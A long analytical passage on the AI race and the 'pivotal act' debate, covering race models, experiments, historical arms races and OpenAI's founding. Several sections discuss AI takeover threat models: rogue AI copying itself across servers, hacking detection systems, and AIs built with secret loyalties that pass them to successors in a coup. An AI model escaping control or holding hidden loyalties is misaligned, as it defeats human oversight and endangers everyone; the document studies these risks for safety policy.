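One reader did not believe that the intention to carry out a pivotal act matters much to the race, because companies already have many other reasons to hurry. Critch gave no measurements, and the effect would be difficult to separate from the ordinary pressures of money and prestige. Even without measurements, his point about fear has some force, because a company that expects a rival to destroy its hardware has more to fear than one that expects only to lose a market, which it could survive.

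Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer that found itself able to perform one should do so. He thought well-meaning developers would then not need to race one another, because each would be equally happy to see another succeed. This works only if the developers recognise one another as well-meaning, and the rivals in Critch's argument are frightened because they don't. Alexander also asked why a team would be systematically biased when it weighed the risk that its own AI was unaligned against the risk of waiting. Critch's account of hiring suggests one reason, which is that a company that recruits people for their willingness to act will have few employees who argue for waiting.

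In the discussion of Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), one participant argued that a company's intentions become irrelevant once it has an aligned AGI. The AGI would persuade its owners to shut down rival projects by force if that was a good idea, and dissuade them if it wasn't. Rivals could foresee this, so the company's earlier attitude should not change their behaviour. But this argument works only if rivals believe that the company's AI is aligned and that its owners will listen to it. Most of the harm Critch describes also happens before any such AI exists.

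### Why the two sides weigh the harm differently

Wentworth accepted that intending a pivotal act causes problems, but complained that Critch listed them without comparing the alternatives. He thought that trying to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than trying to get all the major governments to act, and that this outweighed any reaction from rivals. Critch answered that people who consider the act in isolation leave out the effects their intention has before the act takes place.

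Some invented numbers help explain why neither convinced the other. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of surviving if no developer plans a pivotal act, and a planned act would save it in 10% of the cases where it would otherwise perish. If the plan had no side effects, it would raise the chance of survival to 37%. But if it made rivals so reckless that the chance of surviving without the act fell to 22%, the gain would disappear, because 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.78 is about 0.30.

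Now suppose that the chance of survival without a pivotal act is only 2%. Even if the plan eliminated that chance, the act would still leave a 10% chance of survival. Somebody who already expects disaster therefore has very little to lose from racing. Wentworth and Yudkowsky reason roughly this way, whereas Critch sees a good deal to lose. The calculation favours the act by ignoring the possibility that a failed attempt destroys a world that would have survived.

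### Who should hold the off switch

Critch agrees that humanity should be able to shut down an AI that has escaped onto the internet, or stop a country from developing AGI irresponsibly, even if that means destroying hardware in an emergency. He suggests devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that disables electronics, without a nuclear explosion. These would do less collateral damage than bombs or brainwashing campaigns. He thinks people confuse the need for this ability with the idea that AGI companies should plan to build such devices, which he rejects.

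Yudkowsky called this proposal unfeasible. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. Critch replied that it wasn't productive to give up on persuading mainstream institutions to cooperate.

A government could also misuse an emergency shutdown system. Critch's distinction reduces the fear among AI companies, because none of them would be preparing to attack the others, but countries might fear one another instead.

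### The pivotal process and its "AI immune system"

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months after the first essay, presents Critch's alternative. He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform a pivotal act. But he concludes that if it is so dangerous for any single actor to change the world's course, many actors should each carry out part of the change. He calls the result a pivotal outcome and the joint work a pivotal process.

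Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters, built them and installed them in their own territories. He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would make the world safe, and admitted that it would need many more details and improvements to do that.

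He thinks a process is safer because it can change the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier because it neither keeps alarming everybody else nor requires a laboratory full of people who think like villains. He does not predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved.

Yudkowsky responded by asking how secure the internet would be, whether superhuman AIs would have rewritten all its software, and who would run the emitters and watch every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring, and whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening. A proposal sounds milder if its author leaves the monitoring and enforcement vague, so nobody could tell whether Critch's was less frightening until he made it more specific.

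This is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't show that every pivotal process needs a world dictatorship. Critch's states would enforce the rules on their own territory, as they already do with most laws. But if a state declines to join, the others must either leave it alone, which lets its developers continue, or coerce it, in which case they have to explain what they would do and to whom.

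Some readers examined the engineering. An engineer among them pointed out that a non-nuclear EMP weapon probably still uses a chemical explosive, so that an "emitter" may amount to a missile. He asked whether a system based in the United States would fire one at a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Another reader thought that whoever designed the detector would face four unattractive choices:

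- If the detector is imprecise and fires readily, it will shut down ordinary computers.
- If it is imprecise and fires reluctantly, rogue AIs will escape notice.
- If it is precise but never receives updates, its designers must have foreseen AI systems that did not exist when they built it.
- If it is precise and receives constant updates, a rogue AI can attack the people and computers that supply them.

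The engineer thought that careful design could make the detector hard to hack. Its monitoring computers would send only encrypted messages in a fixed format to a separate supervising machine, and a person would review every alarm before anybody acted on it. But a detector can be wrong without being hacked. Suppose, for illustration, that it checks 100,000 computing sites a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would raise ten false alarms every day, and each time a person would have to decide quickly whether to destroy somebody's data centre.

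Officials would have similar trouble knowing what they were dealing with. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior national security officials and advised him on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, one of the main things they needed before they could shape an international response was to know who or what was behind the attack.

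An emitter might also fail even if it hit the right building. Vox points out that current models already run in several data centres and that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself across the servers it could reach, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. The article covers the work of Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, who complained that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three such options: a high-altitude EMP, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He chose measures that an actor could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. This is a problem for Critch, because an emergency shutdown method that works this quickly would also suit somebody who wanted to perform a pivotal act.

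### "Humanity should do it" as a plan

In a comment on the first essay, a reader objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who advocate pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that shutting down AI projects is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. Those who think it can be persuaded mostly don't favour acting alone anyway. On this view, advocates of pivotal acts were more pessimistic than Critch about institutions, and he had not found a fallacy in their argument.

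The pessimists' own plan has a similar gap. Another reader asked what a company would do after melting the world's GPUs, since every government would regard it as an enemy and surviving or new factories would soon produce replacements. The company would need to defeat or win over every government on Earth, which seemed no easier than convincing them to regulate AI. Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. He suggested that an AGI might use propaganda to avoid angering governments, though he did not offer this as a realistic plan.

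Both sides make the choice sound starker than it is. A third reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and somebody who already ruled the world would need no clever technology. Any realistic strategy needs some of each, and having less of one means needing more of the other. Critch liked this description and related it to a trade-off he had considered writing about, between doing the most good alone and respecting other people's boundaries and consent.

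Bensinger welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but did not want people to shun those who favour pivotal acts. He argued that even somebody who thinks a pivotal act is probably unnecessary might give a 10% chance that it will be needed, and that a stigma against the idea would leave humanity unprepared in those cases. He also distinguished between being "safer" in the sense of causing less harm oneself and in the sense of reducing total harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator blocked new tests, which reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a joint AI project may make fewer mistakes of its own, but its extra participants may slow it down so much that a careless developer overtakes it.

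One of his critics replied that the concept discourages people from looking for small changes that could add up to a solution. The critic estimated a 2 to 5% chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution, and Bensinger gave about the same range for pivotal processes. Neither had data to support his estimate. Their disagreement again came partly from different views of how suddenly AI would advance.

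### Should a few people decide for everyone?

Even a pivotal act that worked would let a small group of people override everyone else. Nate Soares answered this objection in October 2022. He would prefer a healthy worldwide collaboration to guide the arrival of AGI, but since none exists, he thinks preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever can do it. He also doubts that a committee would do it well.

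Soares agrees, however, that a small group must not decide how the long-run future goes. He compares present-day values with those of the ancient Romans, and says it would be a tragedy for any society to lock in its morals. He wants the group to end the acute risk period, make no other lasting decisions, and then hand the future to some process that allows for moral progress. Bensinger compares this to firefighters, who put out a fire before they ask everyone's opinion about the building.

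Soares gives several reasons to expect the group to keep its word:

- With no risk of somebody destroying the world the next day, it could take as long as it needed to choose a good process.
- Anybody able to align an AGI well enough to end the danger has already shown unusual competence and good sense.
- Most people would, on reflection, want to leave room for their morals to improve.
- As far as he knew, all the serious alignment researchers were already looking for ways to avoid deciding the future themselves.

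The last reason is evidence about researchers who held no such power when Soares wrote. The people in charge of a winning project could well be company executives, generals or politicians. Skill at alignment does not guarantee restraint either, since a dictator also needs AI systems that do what he intends. And stopping every other AI project is a very large decision, because it determines who will have the most powerful technology in the world while everyone else waits.

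*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) gives reasons to worry about that waiting period. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. The paper describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them alone. Developers could build AIs with secret loyalties, which those AIs would pass on when they designed their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, designing weapons and political strategy. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup. A coup would not require control of a large army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

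A company able to carry out a forcible pivotal act would already have most of these advantages. It would need AI that obeyed it and far outmatched everyone else's, and it would probably need secrecy, since opponents would try to stop a plan they knew about. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures such as transparency about what AI systems can do, government oversight, and audits of AI systems for secret loyalties. These measures would also make it harder for a company to prepare a pivotal act alone.

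They illustrate the danger with a fictional Dr Reeves, who heads an American government AI project. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he orders his AI workforce to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president is about to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state. His initial motive is protective, much like that of a developer planning a pivotal act, though the story isn't evidence of how likely such a coup is. Commenters connected the warning with racing, and one feared that leaders who took it seriously would put their own allies in charge of AI companies or speed up the race with China.

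Another commenter argued that a takeover by a few people could be the lesser evil. Suppose it would destroy a tenth of the future's value, while a takeover by AI would destroy all of it. If the human takeover ended the race, it would be the better outcome whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%, and many people who worry about AI think it is. This argument would justify much more than a pivotal act. But Davidson had argued earlier that one person's rule over the world might be even worse than rule by AI. Another reply disputed the assumption that a coup would prevent an AI takeover. Most people would oppose a coup, so the people attempting it could not rely on others to supervise their AI systems. They would have to trust the systems, which would make it very easy for an unaligned AI to take power.

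### Disagreements about facts and about values

Wentworth described two ways of rejecting the unilateral act. Critics could make the value judgement that it is so wrong that humanity should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it. Or they could make the factual claim that aiming for it would not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for a joint solution. He expected most critics to mean the factual claim, and Critch's two essays fit that expectation, since nearly all their arguments are about consequences.

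Evidence could therefore settle much of the dispute. If governments agreed on strict limits and enforced them, Wentworth's main reason for preferring to act alone would disappear. A very fast takeoff would leave too little time for Critch's process. Soares's confidence in the winning group also rests on a prediction about how people behave when they hold enormous power, but nobody can test it safely.

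Disagreements about values would still remain. Suppose both sides agreed that a forcible shutdown would cut the risk of extinction from 30% to 20%. Some people would still refuse to let a company impose it without consent, while others would find that refusal indefensible because it lowers humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 70%. How much of the future's value a human dictatorship would destroy is also partly a question of values. One of Soares's readers raised another such question, noting that an open future can include terrible suffering, so anyone who wants to prevent that for good has to fix at least one moral judgement permanently.

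Critch's central claim, that intending to carry out a pivotal act makes rivals race harder and take more risks, is an empirical one. He supported it with reasoning about how frightened competitors behave, but gave no examples of this happening.

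## Does fear of rivals make a race more dangerous? Models and history

The idea that frightened competitors take more risks is older than Critch's essays. Researchers have modelled it mathematically and tested it on volunteers. There are also two historical examples in which the United States started or sped up a weapons programme because it feared a rival that turned out not to be racing.

### A race in which teams choose their own safety

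Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the model to which later work keeps returning. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Its rules are simple:

- Several teams, n in all, compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, which the model picks at random between 0 and some number μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.
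- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the race ends.
- That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level s, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

The letter e stands for enmity, which runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning every precaution, so skill decides most races if μ is 10, and recklessness decides most if μ is 0.1.

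In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real AI research, in which organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose every team chooses the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

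- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival gives it s rather than s × (1 − e), a gain of s × e. The expected benefit is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

At the equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(n × e).

In the paper's formula, safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take every precaution whenever μ is at least n × e.

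With five teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.2 gives full safety and no disasters. An enmity of 0.5 gives s = 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster, and an enmity of 1 gives s = 0.2 and an 80% chance. The teams' average skill is the same in all three cases, so the added risk comes only from how much they mind losing.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams with more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut their precautions to compensate. If everybody knows everybody's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than that margin, which is worthwhile only if it dislikes losing enough. The leader can therefore keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the measure of how much teams dislike losing, up to a maximum of 1.

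Their formulas give these chances of disaster for five teams and μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and called it an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when people learn it.

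Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When no team knows any capability, and μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. But when teams know their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

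### What a known plan for a pivotal act would change

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss pivotal acts, but their formula bears on Critch's claim that planning one provokes rivals. Losing to a competitor that has promised to destroy its rivals' hardware is worse than losing to an ordinary one, so enmity towards it is higher. In the formula, higher enmity reduces safety unless the teams have enough slack.

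The formula assumes that all teams dislike one another equally, but the same reasoning can handle Critch's case, in which the others fear one company. Suppose that four of five teams feel an enmity of 0.2 towards one another but think a win by the fifth, the planner, would be as bad as a disaster. The planner feels an enmity of 0.2 towards everyone. With μ = 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, the four frightened teams choose a safety level of about 0.61, and the planner chooses about 0.67. The chance of disaster rises from zero to about 38%. The planner cuts its precautions because its rivals have become careless, which makes losing to them more dangerous.

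The inference fails in several situations:

- The rivals trust the planner. If they believe that it would stop only reckless projects and would treat everybody fairly afterwards, their enmity need not rise. This is the condition on which Scott Alexander's compromise depended.
- The lead is large and everybody knows it. A leader whose lead is at least as big as its rivals' enmity can take every precaution. A lead of 0.5 is still enough if enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but not if it rises to 1.
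- Skill matters much more than haste. With five teams and μ = 5, even an enmity of 1 leaves everybody fully safe.
- The rivals already regard losing as equivalent to disaster, in which case the plan cannot frighten them any further.
- The rivals never hear about it, though Critch thinks that employees who change jobs would tell them.

The model also leaves out the danger from later developers, which is the main argument for a pivotal act. Its race ends as soon as one team builds an AI, which in effect assumes that every winner stops the others. The model can therefore show the harm that planning a pivotal act does beforehand, but not the danger that the act would remove afterwards.

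### When the first success stops everyone else

*Claim*, a short forum post, argues that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive racing. It compares a race that ends with the first success and one that continues after it. The author used software for the algebra and warned that nobody had checked the results carefully. The game is small enough to solve by hand, and doing so confirms the post's thresholds.

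Suppose two equally capable developers each decide whether to race to build AI. Building the first safe AI is worth 0.5 to a developer, a rival's safe AI is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to both. If neither builds anything, both get 0. Each attempt has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If one success immediately gives the winner control over all other AI development, there is only one attempt, even if both developers race. Otherwise, two racing developers make two attempts, and both must go well to avoid a disaster.

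| One developer's choice | Its expected value if the rival races | Its expected value if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −0.40 | 0 |
| Race, and the first success stops the other | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Race, and both AIs get built | −0.55 | −0.10 |

If the first success is a pivotal act that stops everyone else, a developer whose rival is racing should race too, because the danger is 40% either way and racing gives it an even chance of being the winner. Mutual racing is then stable, but so is mutual restraint. If success doesn't stop the rival, joining the race adds a second danger to the first, so the developer does better to hold back, and mutual restraint is the only stable outcome.

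The claim in the paper's title holds in this example but not in every one. If each attempt is only 10% likely to cause a disaster, both developers race with or without the prospect of a pivotal act. The total danger is then 10% if the first success ends the race and 19% if it doesn't, so the pivotal act makes the world safer. With these payoffs, the threshold is 20%. Below it, a pivotal act removes one of the two dangers, since the developers would race anyway. Above it, the prospect of a pivotal act makes mutual racing stable when it otherwise would not be. In this game, anyone who thinks AGI is very likely to go wrong, as Yudkowsky does, therefore has a reason to worry about pivotal-act plans. He would reply that the real world has more than two developers and that a world in which nobody builds AGI would not last.

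*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post whose author teaches philosophy, analyses the version with a single attempt in more detail. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The post shows that the AI race, which people often describe this way, is a prisoner's dilemma only if disaster is unlikely enough. Otherwise it is a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will.

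The chance of disaster needed to make mutual restraint stable depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough, and if the two are equally large, the chance has to exceed 50%. One reader pointed out that an ageing leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might put a very high value on winning soon, which would raise the threshold for the people whose decisions matter most.

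Although this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, fear of a rival does affect how much trust a pause needs. In the example above, with a single attempt and a 40% chance of disaster, a developer should keep holding back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below 40%. If the rival's victory were worth −0.9 rather than 0, nearly as bad as a disaster, that chance would have to be below 19%. A developer known to be planning a forcible pivotal act would make its rivals harder to reassure, because its victory would look worse to them.

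### What depends on the assumptions

Later models agree with Armstrong and colleagues more about fear than about information or the number of competitors. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) objected that in the older model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Their model makes winning partly a matter of luck, with a parameter for how decisive a small lead is.

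In the two-player version, players who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, knowing about the rival often makes the race safer. Higher enmity still makes the race more dangerous, especially when races are decisive and when the loser's AI could also cause harm.

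This adds a second way a pivotal act could make a race worse, because it would turn a small technical lead into total control. The economist Mattias Polborn found something similar in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, every player ends up with a technology and uses it to compete for a prize. Loosening the restrictions on the technology makes it stronger, but it may cross an unknown line beyond which everybody dies. If a stronger technology is likely enough to decide the contest, all the players remove all restrictions, even if they value the prize far less than they fear the catastrophe.

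In this model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the boldest player. A more cautious player reduces its own chance of winning without making the world safer, so it loosens its restrictions until it matches the boldest. If that is right, a company planning a pivotal act might do harm by frightening only the rival that already takes the most risks.

Polborn also found that a contest between two players is more dangerous than one among many, provided that the players value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. With more players, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins, so each player gains less from a small loosening. That gain is proportional to (n − 1)/n² for n players, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

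A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They modelled firms that have to divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas in the earlier model a firm that showed restraint lost only competitive strength. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

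So there is no settled answer to whether fewer developers would mean a safer race, and none of these models alone is enough to justify merging companies or breaking them up. A more useful result of the 2026 model is that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety, its competitors slow down too, and everybody can end up better off. Rivals have no reason to respond to a promise they don't believe. A pivotal-act plan has the opposite effect, because it leads rivals to expect that they will lose everything if they slow down.

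### People playing the race

None of these models shows that people behave as the equations predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 online participants, each playing a company competing with one other. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a 100-unit prize.

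Unsafe choices could hurt only a winner or a player who tied, by causing a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. The chance of a setback grew with the proportion of the player's choices that had been Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in the exploratory analysis that followed was that participants copied aggression. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds that this player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

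The effect in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both had played Safe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). These patterns were found afterwards, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The researchers also warn that the patterns do not establish causation.

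The experiment supports the part of Critch's argument in which one competitor's recklessness spreads to another. It doesn't show that rivalry makes people reckless in the first place, because it had no comparison group without rivals. Another limit is that a setback hurt only the participant who suffered it. Participants who would gamble with their own winnings might behave differently if a mistake wiped out everyone's.

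AI models have played the same game, with less informative results. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human participants. The researchers identified eleven common patterns of play, and the human participants used all of them. GPT-5-nano and Anthropic's two Claude models kept almost entirely to two or three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's series of moves fitted none of the eleven.

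The models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore do not treat a plausible series of moves as evidence of strategy. Simulating an AI race with language models as the players may measure the models and the wording of the instructions more than the race.

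### The German bomb and the missile gap

The nearest historical example of Critch's mechanism is the race for the atomic bomb. By 1939, the physicist Leó Szilárd had kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. That August, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt in a letter to start an atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd believed that Hitler would use a monopoly on the bomb to conquer the world. In the model's terms, he felt extreme enmity towards one competitor because of what he expected it to do after winning.

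Germany, the United States' rival, was not racing to build an atomic bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, draws on histories by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg to recount how Hitler decided against a serious bomb programme in June 1942. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and materials. His chief nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The American project had barely begun by then, and in its peak year it would cost 0.4% of US economic output.

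The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and he left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to do so, and the authorities threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three months later.

American scientists also worried about igniting the atmosphere, and their response is a rare example of how people in a race choose a safety level. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later set a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk was just below it. Polborn calls this precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists' theory was correct. One early hydrogen bomb test released two and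 a half times the expected energy because its designers had left out a reaction.

Emery and colleagues say the Americans favoured speed partly because they were uncertain about German progress. That is plausible, though Compton's limit was still very strict by the standards of the AI debate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI.

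Belfield's other case concerns long-range nuclear missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested one and launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. Ellsberg, who later became famous for leaking government secrets, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem at RAND. He and a colleague didn't join RAND's pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

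According to a new estimate in June 1961, the Soviet Union had four missiles and the United States about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had chosen not to build them in large numbers. That October an American official revealed in a speech that the American government knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had just made a conciliatory move over Berlin and seems to have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested.

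Belfield thinks that fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade, and that the imagined missile gap brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened without those fears. The two cases are also mostly about speed, whereas the models are about precautions, so the cases support the claim that frightened rivals hurry but not the claim that they take more risks.

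They also weaken Critch's argument. The Americans were frightened enough to hurry even though neither rival had announced a plan to destroy American weapons laboratories, and Germany had no serious programme. A company that publicly rejected pivotal acts might therefore still frighten its competitors, who would have to guess what it would do with an overwhelming advantage.

Readers of Belfield's account objected that he was judging with hindsight. One argued that the scientists were right to act on what they knew, since a murderous regime might have got the bomb first. Belfield agreed that their decision was defensible at the time, but he was troubled that the work continued after the facts came out, and that the United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either. He thinks stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it.

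Another reader pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that fitted his point. The United States had also underestimated a rival, expecting the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb when it needed four years. Belfield replied that he wanted to give people a cautionary tale to remember and had not tried to show which mistake is more common. He mentions two more cases of overestimating a rival. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers when it had about thirty, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme partly because it wrongly assumed that the Americans were secretly running one too.

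### When the rivals are real

In 2026, competing AI developers sell their models to the public, and Epoch AI's index shows different companies taking the lead within months of one another. A company that says "others will build it anyway" therefore has far stronger evidence that its rivals exist than Szilárd had about Germany.

But he also needed to know what Germany would do if the United States did nothing. In the case of AI, a released model shows what a company could do a few months ago, but not how fast the company would go if others slowed down, or whether its government is planning a much larger project. Belfield was mainly worried about a national project of that kind, which a government might start because it believed a foreign government already had.

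A rival's progress may also depend on the leader's. The Soviet Union caught up in four years with the help of spies inside the American project, so American work contributed to the bomb programme that the Americans later feared. The follower in Gan's scenario depends on the leader in a similar way. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes one's opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer whose rivals are close behind can be wrong to assume that they would have been there without it.

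Belfield suggests looking for evidence before joining a race. Governments could watch whether leading researchers stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power are in use and how much other governments are spending. Armstrong and colleagues' result about ignorance doesn't contradict this, because in their model everybody is already racing, and the dangerous discovery is that two teams are close. By contrast, learning in 1942 that Germany had stopped would have been good news for the Americans. AI companies would probably find that they are close, judging by their public models, but a government that suspects a secret foreign project might find that there isn't one.

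Secrecy makes this harder to find out and can keep a mistake from being corrected. American officials classified the estimate of four Soviet missiles above top secret, so most people working on the missile gap could not learn that there was no gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that an AI race will increase secrecy too.

One reader further concluded from Belfield's history that people should avoid making plans around pivotal acts, and that AI companies should stop excusing their work by assuming that others are probably even closer to AGI. Belfield agreed with both points.

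## AI companies that joined the race to make it safer

Two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were founded by people who thought advanced AI was dangerous. The founders expected it to arrive whatever they did, and believed the world would be safer if they were among the people building it. Neither company planned to stop its rivals by force.

### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI's version of the argument appears in an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to the businessman Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, which became public through a later court case between them. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed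 a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

Even if nobody can stop AI, a new competitor would not necessarily improve matters. A second project would not remove Google's, so the outcome depends largely on how Google would respond to a serious rival, which the email does not discuss.

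A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which seemed to him the safest future. He suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this wasn't obvious. The plan was meant to spread power widely, but it relied on the judgement of a small group, much as a pivotal act would. Altman also advised delaying a public letter on regulation until the project was under way.

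OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reacted to each other from the start. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone on his team, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency", and said he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". But overestimating a rival can also fuel a race, as it did when the United States built missiles to close a gap that did not exist.

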